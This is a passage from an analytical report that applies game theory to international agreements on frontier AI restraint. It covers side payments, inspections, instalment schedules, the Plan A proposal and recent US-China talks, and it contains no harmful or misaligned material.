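A leader can also reduce temptation by making defeat less costly. In the running example, if a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, the winner's advantage W falls from 1 to 0.7, and the C below which the follower is tempted falls from 2.79 to

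0.7/0.15 × 0.777 × 0.731 − 1 = 1.65

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the loser gets 0.3 as a spill-over and the winner still gets 1. If the winner shared 0.3 of its own payoff instead, it would keep 0.7. The next table compares the two cases, assuming that states share only if both have shown restraint.

| Arrangement | Follower tempted if C is below | Leader tempted if C is below |
|---|---|---|
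| No sharing | 2.79 | 0.39 |
| Free spill-over of 0.3 to the loser | 1.65 | Never tempted |
| Whoever wins gives the loser 0.3 | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| Only the leader gives 0.3 if it wins | 0.44 | 1.97 |

Joint restraint is stable only if C exceeds both figures in a row. Sharing by whichever state wins meets this condition slightly more easily than a free spill-over does, even though the winner gives something up. The reason is that a spill-over also benefits a state that races and loses, whereas a state that breaks a sharing agreement forfeits its share. When only the leader shares, the follower has almost no temptation to race, but the leader's temptation grows.

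A smaller share would often be enough. When C is 2, the follower would accept 10% of the prize from a leader that won after both had restrained, and the leader could give up to 30% and still prefer restraint to racing. These are shares of everything the winner gains, including power over the loser. If only half of that is revenue, the range becomes 20% to 61% of revenue. A government worried mainly about its security may not accept money as a substitute at all.

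### A rival close to the frontier

Two states of nearly equal capability are the most likely to be in an assurance game, so the first things to offer a close rival should be verification and a fast response, perhaps with insurance against a secret race. No side payment is needed if neither state is tempted to race, and if both are, the payment needed is more than the rivals can afford. Persuading a close rival to forgo frontier AI would cost far more, about 0.45 of the prize at a C of 2.

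It is unclear whether China is close enough to the United States to have a serious chance of winning the AI race. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and notes that the parties' incentives may depend sensitively on this gap. Nobody knows how to convert a seven-month gap into a probability of winning, so an American negotiator would have to plan for the possibility that China needs payment as well as the possibility that it mainly needs reassurance.

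The most detailed plan for such an agreement is *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the delay would allow time to make AI safe, spread its benefits and prevent a few people from gaining unprecedented power.

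*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, explains how the two countries could reach an agreement without trusting each other. They would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all into data centres that both can audit. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret programme using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Companies would keep building AI below a capability ceiling, which both countries would raise at the same time and rate.

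The audits are reassurance, but the plan also contains a very large payment, the enforced tie. According to the essay, China has reason to accept because it is losing the race and a tie would be better. In the running example, closing a lead of 0.1 raises the follower's chance of winning after joint restraint from 27% to 50%. This gain of 0.23 comes entirely from the leader and is about three times the minimum payment at a C of 2. The leader would prefer to race alone from its existing lead unless its C was above 2.06. One advantage of the tie over cash is that its value rises with the value of winning.

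Two states with equal AI capability might not stay equal in power. In the essay's example, if the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's after ten years than at the start. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor, so the two governments would have to agree on much more than the pace of research.

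The plan explains why China might accept the deal more fully than it explains why the United States would offer it. The essay openly assumes that America makes wise choices in the scenario, while other countries have to behave believably. Anyone advising the leading state on such a deal would still have to show that a tie was worth more to it than racing on while ahead.

Side payments might even have to go from follower to leader. Aarne and Petrie point out that the follower could offer concessions to a leader with little interest in joining. If the leader in the running example has a C of 0, it needs 0.054 to prefer joint restraint to racing alone. A follower can offer that much if its own C is above 3.37. China, for example, could offer secure supplies of minerals. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China had suspended a ban on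 exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November 2026.

### A follower that could catch up

A state further behind has more to gain from racing while the leader holds back, so it is more likely to need a payment. The leader needs a good chance of detecting a breach, since otherwise the follower could take the money and race anyway. The table gives the minimum payments, as fractions of the prize, when C is 2. The last column assumes the leader slows down once it has no rival.

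| Leader's lead | Follower's chance if both restrain | Payment for joint restraint | Payment to forgo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | None | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 12% | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Joint restraint costs less than a tenth of the prize, however far behind the follower is. The price of forgoing falls steeply as the follower's distance from the leader grows, because the follower gives up a smaller chance of winning. So a leader that wants a distant follower to forgo frontier AI should ask before the follower catches up. If the prize is worth $10 trillion, even the lowest price in the table (0.016 before rounding) is about $160 billion, but that is a small fraction of what waiting would cost.

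These prices leave out a follower's power to do damage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller considers how a leader could avoid a preventive attack on its AI programme. One of his three strategies is to reassure and reward potential attackers, for instance with technology-sharing agreements that make the status quo better for them than an attack. A follower with capable hackers could therefore ask for more than the table suggests, even if it has almost no chance of winning the race.

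Followers could also combine their resources. As of January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted mainly the United States and China as frontier AI states, though companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were pursuing the same capabilities. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that such "bridge powers" could probably pool enough computing power to produce frontier models within a few years. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But it says that keeping up as the frontier advances would probably take much more investment, so the bridge powers seem more likely to build a good model than to overtake the leaders. Still, the possibility of combining lets them demand more for forgoing frontier AI, and a leader that bargained with each country separately could offer too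 little.

For these states, a revenue share combined with access to models that the leader runs does fairly well on the four questions. Both become more valuable as AI improves, and the leader can stop both after a breach. The follower still wouldn't know what the leader will do with its advantage, though a seat on the governing body might let it find out. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) creates an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. States with significant power or influence over AI development can be added later, but the treaty favours a small number of parties so that the agreement can adapt quickly. The followers with the most to give up are therefore also the most likely to get a seat, which seems right if the seat is meant as an inducement.

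Some inducements could go to companies instead of governments. In the same collection as Mueller, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would enforce standards to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Firms would join because governments would pay more for compliant products and shut others out of valuable markets. The cartel would not stop a government determined to race, but it could give the companies that government relies on a reason to object.

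### A state with no frontier programme

A state that cannot compete to build frontier AI gives up little by agreeing not to. The leading state is more likely to ask it to track its chips, refuse to host secret training runs, and apply the same export rules as everyone else. A government may prefer to leave these duties to others, particularly if it earns money from data centres. This is a suasion problem. One possible remedy, based on the Montreal Protocol, is to cover the state's costs if it joins and restrict its trade if it stays out.

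The payments should be closer to the $2.27 billion that rich countries had paid into the Montreal Protocol's fund by July 2007 than to a share of the gains from frontier AI, although nobody has estimated what it would cost to meet an AI agreement's duties. The state would welcome assurance that the leading AI states are restraining themselves, but this would not change its own costs or its temptation to avoid them.

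Published proposals largely follow this pattern. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe proposed a coalition whose members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems, and stop non-members from undercutting these rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a related scheme in which an international organisation would certify states that met its standards and restricted trade in AI products with uncertified states. According to the review, if the United States and China adopted this trade rule, other states would have a powerful incentive to sign, since staying out would cut them off from the two main suppliers.

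It may be harder to find a benefit that these states would not get anyway. Dennis and colleagues warn that market forces may make benefit sharing redundant, noting that people in most countries can already use the leading chatbots. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that Beijing is courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, which anyone can download and run. A promise of access to American models is worth less to a government that can get a free Chinese model without signing an agreement.

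Many governments want control more than access. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* tracks 185 projects by countries seeking AI capacity of their own, and 59% of them concern infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers. One motive is fear of dependence on the United States or China. This conflicts with the test of withdrawal, because the recipient wants to keep an inducement that a leader wants to be able to take back. Dennis and colleagues list coercion among the dangers of benefit sharing for the same reason.

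Plan A offers these states data centres on their own territory, access to AI, and a share of the wealth it creates. A jointly inspected data centre is a sensible compromise, since the host gets the building and the jobs while others can see what the chips are doing. The contributor's essay calls such sharing a "nice gesture" rather than a necessity, arguing that no other country can do much with AI. That seems too dismissive, because the bridge powers could pool their resources and a country without its own programme could still host someone else's secret one.

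### Paying in step with restraint

The timing of a payment can defeat its purpose, whoever the recipient is. The recipient keeps a lump sum paid at signing whether it restrains or races, so the payment raises R and T by the same amount and leaves the incentive to race unchanged. If the leader instead promises installments, it can stop them after a breach, but it can also stop them once the follower has fallen too far behind to object. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a form of this problem among its open research questions: what recourse would there be against a party that had sole control of AI development and broke its agreements?

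Paying in instalments can keep the two sides' obligations roughly in balance. Suppose a follower starts 0.1 behind the leader and agrees to forgo frontier AI for 0.34 of the prize. As the follower closes its laboratories, the leader's lead widens and the follower loses bargaining power. The last column of the previous table shows how much bargaining power the follower has left at each stage, so the leader can pay for each loss as it happens.

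| Stage | Payment due | Total received | Value of restarting the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing, lead of 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Lead reaches 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Lead reaches 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Lead reaches 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Programme dismantled | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0 |

The last two columns add up to 0.34 at every stage. The follower can restart with little loss if the leader stops paying, but if it restarts after a payment, it starts from further back. About 70% of the money is due by the time the lead reaches 0.3, because the follower gives up the most in the early steps. If the leader insisted on paying mainly at the end, the follower would in effect be lending it most of the price.

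One side still has to move first at each stage. The leader could place the next instalment in escrow with a neutral party, which would release it once inspectors confirm the step and return it if they do not. Smaller stages would further reduce what either side could lose. With 40 stages, the average instalment would be less than 0.01.

The schedule works only while the lead widens gradually. If the leader reached a decisive capability between two instalments, it could withhold the rest and perhaps seize what was in escrow. The follower could keep its best computers under seal until the final payment and restart them if the leader defaulted. But sealed computers would also give the follower a head start in a breakout, so the leader would want inspectors on site.

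When both states hold back, they can match each other's steps instead of paying for them. For example, each could move the same proportion of its chips into inspected data centres every month, so that neither gets far ahead of the other in compliance. They should not leave the most important steps until the end, as the United States and North Korea did. A leading state with more chips will have more to move each month and may need to start earlier.

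### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials discussed AI shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. After the summit, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, with the next exchange due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that the two sides had not made clear which incidents would qualify or what they would tell each other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the talks must not drift towards "global governance".

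Experts who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA had modest expectations of the talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other about them. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought the talks could help build confidence, but that cooperation was harder because China was close enough behind to believe it could catch up.

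The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the November meeting in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but announced no major breakthrough. The next day, Trump said that they had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

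Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. These accounts of Shenzhen describe what the leaders said, and none reports that the two sides shared a test method or an incident through the dialogue.

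The two governments have agreed only on limited reassurance. The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident with an AI system for an attack. It cannot show either government that the other is restraining its frontier programme, because neither has promised to do so. Exchanging testing methods would share safety techniques, with the mixed effects on temptation described above, but it might also give officials a better idea of how seriously the other side takes the danger.

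Nothing announced so far is a payment for restraint. The two governments plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, but they have not made the cuts depend on anything either does about AI. The United States has also been restricting access to advanced chips, which might be what China most wants in return for restraint. On 16 November, three days before the summit, it issued new rules against remote access to certain advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China opposed the rules. Trump said after the trip that he wanted to sell China only older chips.

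With the new rules, the American government is restricting one of the safer inducements without asking for anything in return, though it may have good security reasons for doing so. Rented time on chips abroad is easier to monitor and withdraw than chips delivered to China. Chips may also be losing their value as an inducement. TechRadar quotes Bessent as saying Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 processors, the best they can get under licence, as China tries to build its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right, the United States still has time to offer access to computing power in exchange for restraint, though the offer will be worth less as Chinese chipmakers catch up.

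## When the problem is misread or misrepresented

A designer can misjudge a state in two ways. If the designer offers only reassurance to a state that is tempted to race, that state may refuse, or may sign and cheat. If the designer pays a state that would have held back once it was sure its rival would too, the money is wasted and other states learn to ask for payment.

Failing to pay a tempted follower can hurt the leader much more than paying one that isn't tempted. In the running example at a C of 2, the follower's temptation is 0.073. Suppose the leader would discover a breach too late to race but in time to withhold a payment. Paying 0.073 then keeps the follower in the agreement. If the leader doesn't pay and the follower cheats, the leader's payoff falls from 0.731 to 0.191, a loss more than seven times the payment. The leader should therefore pay if it thinks there is more than about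 a 14% chance that the follower is tempted. Better monitoring weakens the case for paying, since an 18% chance of a timely response is enough to deter this follower. (This section's new figures for the running example again come from the formulas of Roussel and colleagues.)

### How each error shows itself

A tempted state that is offered only reassurance may refuse outright. Its objections will tend to shift, because no evidence about the leader's conduct would change its choice. If the leader opens a data centre to inspectors, for example, the state might find a new fault in the draft agreement. The refusal delays an agreement, but the leader can still return with a payment or a threat.

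A quick acceptance is more worrying, because a state that plans to cheat has little reason to bargain hard for access to the leader's sites. It will also want to limit access to its own. After the agreement, inspectors may find unrecorded chips or learn that well-known engineers are working at undisclosed locations. None of these signs is conclusive. For example, a government that intends to comply may also restrict access to its sites to protect military secrets.

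A state that only needed reassurance is likely to agree on a price quickly but keep asking what the leader is doing. After signing, it may keep its programme ready to restart because it still doesn't know whether the leader will hold back. At a C of 3, a promise of 0.073 for joint restraint lowers the confidence the follower needs in the leader's restraint from 86% to 56%. If the follower sees only a 50% chance that the leader will hold back, it will still race. The leader then owes nothing, but it has negotiated over payment when the follower needed assurance.

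Overpayment is usually easier to reverse than a secret breach, which the leader cannot undo once it has produced a decisive capability. A leader that overpays can stop the instalments, although other governments will remember the price. The main exception is payment in chips or model weights, which the leader cannot take back.

Research on the Cold War suggests a way to test the diagnosis. In *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, Plous (1985) surveyed American senators and people standing in for Soviet political elites. The results fitted what he called a perceptual dilemma, in which both sides like joint disarmament best but each believes the other would rather arm alone. In a later experiment published under the same title, Plous (1987) found that disarmament initiatives produced significantly more cooperation among people in a perceptual dilemma than among those in a prisoner's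 dilemma. Both groups kept competing under the status quo.

A leader could therefore take a small conciliatory step and see whether the follower matches it. Matching the step has to require some sacrifice, since even a tempted state would match one that required none. The survey has a similar weakness, because senators have reason to say they would disarm if the other side did, whether or not they would.

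### Why a state misstates what it wants

Fearon gave the general reason in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). States know more than others do about their own capabilities and resolve, and they can gain by misrepresenting them. Here they have an incentive to misrepresent in both directions.

A follower with a C of 3 would restrain itself without payment if it trusted the leader. If it can convince the leader that its C is 2, it collects at least 0.073, and perhaps as much as the 0.223 that a leader with a C of 2 can afford. It can do this without fabricating anything, by publicising its most ambitious laboratory and letting its generals talk about falling behind.

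A tempted follower can gain by appearing trustworthy. Suppose it signs an agreement that includes no payment and gives the leader only a 10% chance of catching a breach in time. It expects 0.301 from cheating and 0.269 from complying. To get it to admit its temptation and accept a stricter agreement that it could not profitably break, the leader would have to pay it the difference of 0.032, plus enough to offset the burden of stricter inspections.

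A follower that admits it is tempted to race also takes a risk, because the leader may respond by racing or by sabotaging the follower's data centres instead of paying. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning to this situation and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. It attributes this risk more to states' inability to make binding commitments than to poor information about each other's wishes, so better information would leave much of the risk in place.

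Public statements do little to distinguish the two kinds of state. In 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expressed concern about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Roussel and colleagues count it among the signs that governments see a growing danger. They may be right, but a state that meant to race could have signed it just as easily.

### When threatening to build brings concessions

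Governments have traded restraint for concessions before. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe 2017) examines states that used nuclear latency, the technical capacity to build a bomb, to extract concessions from the United States. Japan threatened to keep an unrestricted civil nuclear programme while it sought the return of Okinawa. Italy did the same to get more military help through NATO. In 1979 American officials suspected that Pakistan wanted its nuclear technology partly as a "bargaining chip" and might stop short of a weapon if offered enough in return.

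*Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) lists 19 such episodes between 1956 and 2015, including some aimed at the Soviet Union. Six succeeded, two partly succeeded and eleven failed. Some of the states that failed could have built a bomb at short notice, which counts against the common belief that a state's leverage grows as it gets closer to having one.

The explanation is that the state has to make two things credible at once. It must convince the great power that it will build the bomb if it gets nothing, and that it will stop if it gets what it wants. A state with a primitive programme fails at the first. A state on the verge of a bomb has trouble with the second, for three reasons:

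- Changing course costs more at home as the programme matures.
- Leaders have often handed control of large projects to officials and organisations that want to keep them.
- The costs of making a deal may outweigh what it brings.

Volpe finds that leverage works best at a middle level of capability, when a state has what it needs to produce fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium in a bomb's core) but has not yet produced it on a large scale. Japan and West Germany failed to use their leverage at lower levels but later succeeded. At higher levels, North Korea and Iran could still put pressure on Washington, but their leaders seemed to find it harder to turn back.

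His ratings record whether the great power gave in, so they cannot show how many of the states were bluffing. In a case rated a success, the great power may have made a fair exchange for real restraint or a concession to a state that was never going to build. The detailed evidence also comes from only four countries.

If the finding carries over to frontier AI, a follower's bargaining power may be greatest when it has the data centres and staff for a frontier programme but not yet the ministries and companies that depend on one. In the running example, the price of joint restraint is also highest at a middle distance, a lead of about 0.2, but for a different reason. A follower at that distance has a poor chance of winning if it pauses and a fair chance if it races. The boundary would be much harder to locate than in the nuclear case, because uranium enrichment is a visible industrial step,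 whereas better algorithms keep changing how many chips a frontier model needs. And Volpe's great powers faced much weaker states, unlike a leader facing a close rival.

### A menu that separates the two kinds of state

Economists often deal with hidden preferences by offering options that lead people with different preferences to choose differently. A leader could offer the follower either a small payment with light inspection, or a larger payment with intrusive inspection and a deposit that the follower forfeits if caught cheating. Ideally, a state that needs only reassurance would choose the first option, and a state tempted to build frontier AI anyway would choose the second.

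Suppose the follower trusts the leader to restrain. It keeps its payment unless the leader catches it cheating in time. If caught, it loses the payment and any deposit, and the leader races. The menu then has to meet three conditions:

- The extra payment in the intrusive option is no more than the extra inspection costs a state that needs only reassurance.
- The extra payment is at least what that inspection costs a tempted state, plus what the tempted state would gain by taking the light option and cheating.
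- The inspection and the deposit together make cheating unprofitable under the intrusive option.

The first two conditions can both hold only if intrusive inspection is a greater burden for the state that needs reassurance than for the state tempted to cheat. The difference must be at least as large as the tempted state's gain from cheating under light inspection.

Suppose the light option pays 0.01 and has a 10% chance of timely detection, while the intrusive option pays 0.065, has a 30% chance of timely detection and includes a deposit of 0.1. Suppose also that intrusive inspection is as bad as losing 0.06 for a follower with a C of 3, because its data centres also do sensitive military or commercial work, but only as bad as losing 0.02 for a follower with a C of 2.

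| The follower's choice | C of 3, needs reassurance | C of 2, tempted |
|---|---|---|
| Light option, complies | **0.279** | 0.279 |
| Light option, cheats | 0.211 | 0.310 |
| Intrusive option, complies | 0.274 | **0.314** |
| Intrusive option, cheats | 0.063 | 0.214 |

Each follower's best result is in bold. Both do better than in an open race, where they would get −0.221 and −0.071, so neither has a reason to refuse the menu. Each picks the option meant for it and then complies.

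The example depends on the assumed inspection costs. If intrusive inspection costs both followers 0.04, the tempted one wants at least 0.071 extra to choose it, and the other will then choose it too. The deposit does not help separate them, since a state that intends to comply expects to get its deposit back whichever preferences it has. A designer has no general reason to expect a link between a state's preferences and its cost of inspection, though there might be one. For example, a government may be content to forgo the next generation of AI because it already relies heavily on the present one, which intrusive inspectors would see.

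The menu also fails if the leader is slightly wrong about the follower. If the follower's C is 1.9 instead of 2, it does best by taking the light option and cheating, so the leader would wrongly identify it as trustworthy. A follower may also avoid the intrusive option for fear of revealing that it is tempted to cheat, which the leader could use in later talks.

Delay might distinguish the two more reliably, since a race is worse for a state that fears losing control. A follower with a C of 3 loses 0.49 if the agreement fails and both race, and one with a C of 2 loses 0.34. So the first should be quicker to accept a small payment, while the second may hold out for a larger one. But delay lets the race continue, so a designer should not seek it out. Still, there is some reason to take a long refusal that hurts the refusing state more seriously than a complaint.

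### One offer for an uncertain diagnosis

The leader can avoid much of this difficulty by offering only the intrusive option, so that a tempted follower can no longer choose light inspection and cheat. With the same payment and deposit, a follower with a C as low as about 1.1 would then comply, whereas the menu failed at 1.9.

The single offer leaves the leader 0.055 worse off than the menu if the follower needed only reassurance, and no worse off if the follower was tempted. The follower that needed only reassurance ends with 0.274 instead of 0.279, so most of the larger payment it receives just makes up for the inspection. The leader's possible loss of 0.055 is small compared with the 0.54 it could lose from a secret breach, which the single offer guards against.

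The follower still has to trust the leader, so the offer should also open the leader's sites to inspection on the same terms. It could also include insurance against a secret race by the leader, at little cost. The deposit and inspections restrain a follower tempted to race, while access to the leader's sites and the insurance reassure a fearful one. The payment makes the package acceptable to either kind of follower. It can be small if refusing the offer would lead to an open race. If the leader would hold back even after a refusal, the payment must also cover what a tempted follower would gain by racing alone.

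Cost is the obvious objection. Princeton SPIA's *When do side payments between countries generate positive results* summarises Ethan Kapstein's review of the research on side payments. He found that both sides are more likely to keep to a payment that puts little political or economic strain on them. He recommends thinking of payments as a continuing flow, which means they will probably be small. Industrial countries have paid poorer ones billions less for climate measures than they promised, so a follower would have good reason to doubt a very large offer. This favours a modest payment combined with inspection over trying to buy restraint outright.

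Volpe's history gives some support to the worry about precedent. North Korea won concessions with explicit threats in the early 1990s and tried again in the 2000s, without success. But refusing to bargain can encourage secrecy. After 1974, exporters tightened controls on nuclear technology and alliances grew firmer. Only four states tried to use their nuclear latency as leverage before the Cold War ended, and all four failed. Volpe adds that the same controls drove the next generation of would-be nuclear states to hide their programmes. A leading AI state that never offered side payments for restraint might likewise face fewer demands but more secret programmes.

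Publishing the terms would limit the damage. If the leader pays any state the documented cost of hosting intrusive inspections, a state gains little by exaggerating its ambitions. Paying reluctant states extra would instead reward whichever government sounds most reluctant.

### Whether a payment strengthens a rival

A leader may refuse even a cheap and effective payment because it would make a rival stronger. Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states care about how gains are divided as well as how large they are, because nothing prevents a partner from becoming an enemy. He cited Kenneth Waltz's warning that if two states split a gain two to one, the state with the larger share may use the difference to damage or destroy the other. Lieshout quotes Grieco as concluding that a state will decline, leave or sharply limit cooperation if it thinks its partners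 are gaining more, even when it would gain a great deal itself.

A simple formula captures the idea. If V is a state's own payoff and V′ its rival's, the state values an outcome at

V − k(V′ − V)

where k is its sensitivity to the gap. With k at zero, it cares only about its own payoff. In the running example at a C of 2, suppose both states have the same k. As k rises, the follower needs a larger payment, because joint restraint leaves it behind, and the leader can afford less, because it minds the follower's gain. Once k passes about 0.17, no payment satisfies both.

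Concern about the gap can also change which problem a state faces. At a C of 3, the follower prefers joint restraint to racing alone by only 0.02, and a k slightly over 0.03 removes that preference. The leader would be tempted to race alone only if its k exceeded 1.4. These figures probably overstate the effect, because the winner's advantage in the model already includes much of the harm of losing to a rival, and a designer who adds k for the same fear counts that harm twice.

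Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that concerns about relative gains impede cooperation between two states, but argued that they matter much less if the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. The running example supports the first claim for the leader, which has a wide margin in favour of restraint, but not for the follower. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal offered a further proof that his result about the number of competitors did not depend on those assumptions. Even if Snidal is right about that result, a contest between two leading AI powers is close to the two-state case, where he accepted that these concerns impede cooperation.

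Grieco's own evidence complicates the objection to payment. He noted that states have used side payments to even out unequal gains. Italy and Ireland received special subsidies to join the European Monetary System, and Sweden offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry. A follower that accepts a lasting disadvantage in AI has the same complaint about unequal gains, and a payment partly answers it. The leader then worries mostly about what the follower can do with the payment. Help with medicine or ordinary infrastructure narrows the gap in wealth while adding less to a rival's military power than chips would, though it always frees some of the follower's own money for other uses.

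### Divided governments and changing problems

So far, this report has treated each government as having a single set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that countless smaller games go on inside each country. They point to the four-year American presidential election cycle, which rewards short-term decisions that may conflict with the country's long-term interest. A finance ministry may want the payment, a security service may want the capability, and a scientific academy may fear the system itself, but negotiators often meet only the officials most willing to talk.

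A designer should therefore identify who could reverse the decision, and check whether the offer would be enough for the most tempted group with a realistic chance of taking control. If a government with a C of 3 may soon give way to one with a C of 2, an agreement that relies on reassurance alone may not survive the change. The present government could place a deposit abroad that its successor would lose by racing. Volpe describes a related tactic in nuclear bargaining, in which leaders limit their own later choices by giving control to other elites or building public support. The same methods can entrench a programme if the people who gain control of it want to keep it.

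Preferences also change without a change of government. Plous (1993) argued in *The Nuclear Arms Race* that Soviet and American preferences resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War, but that a perceptual dilemma later described them better. If he was right, policies designed to deter an opponent tempted to defect may have continued after the opponent was no longer tempted.

A state can start out facing neither problem. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose in each round between safe and unsafe development, with a T of 2.4, a P of 2, an R of 1 and an S of 0.6. Each round taken alone is what Oye called deadlock, because both players do better when both are unsafe. Without a risk of disaster, each player would expect 68 over the whole race if both were always unsafe, and 59 if both were always safe.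 But unsafe development builds up a risk that a player loses its whole payoff. Once that risk can exceed about 13%, both would do better being safe, and the deadlock becomes a dilemma. A government that sees no danger may therefore have nothing to negotiate about until its own scientists persuade it that there is one.

In the running example, a shrinking lead can have the same effect as growing fear. A follower with a C of 2.5 needs a side payment of 0.060 to accept joint restraint at a lead of 0.2, and 0.027 at a lead of 0.1. At a lead of 0.05, it needs only confidence in the leader. A technique that made fast development safer would make racing tempting again, and the approaching end of a pause might do the same. Roussel and colleagues expect pausing to stay rational only until further safety work brings smaller gains than getting ahead of the rival.

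An agreement should therefore let the parties revise the payment and the inspections at fixed dates. The revisions should be based on facts that both sides can check, such as the number of chips in each country or the results of agreed tests. Even then, a follower might hide its progress to keep its payment. Fear of losing control is a worse basis for revision, since each government would report whatever level of fear got it better terms.
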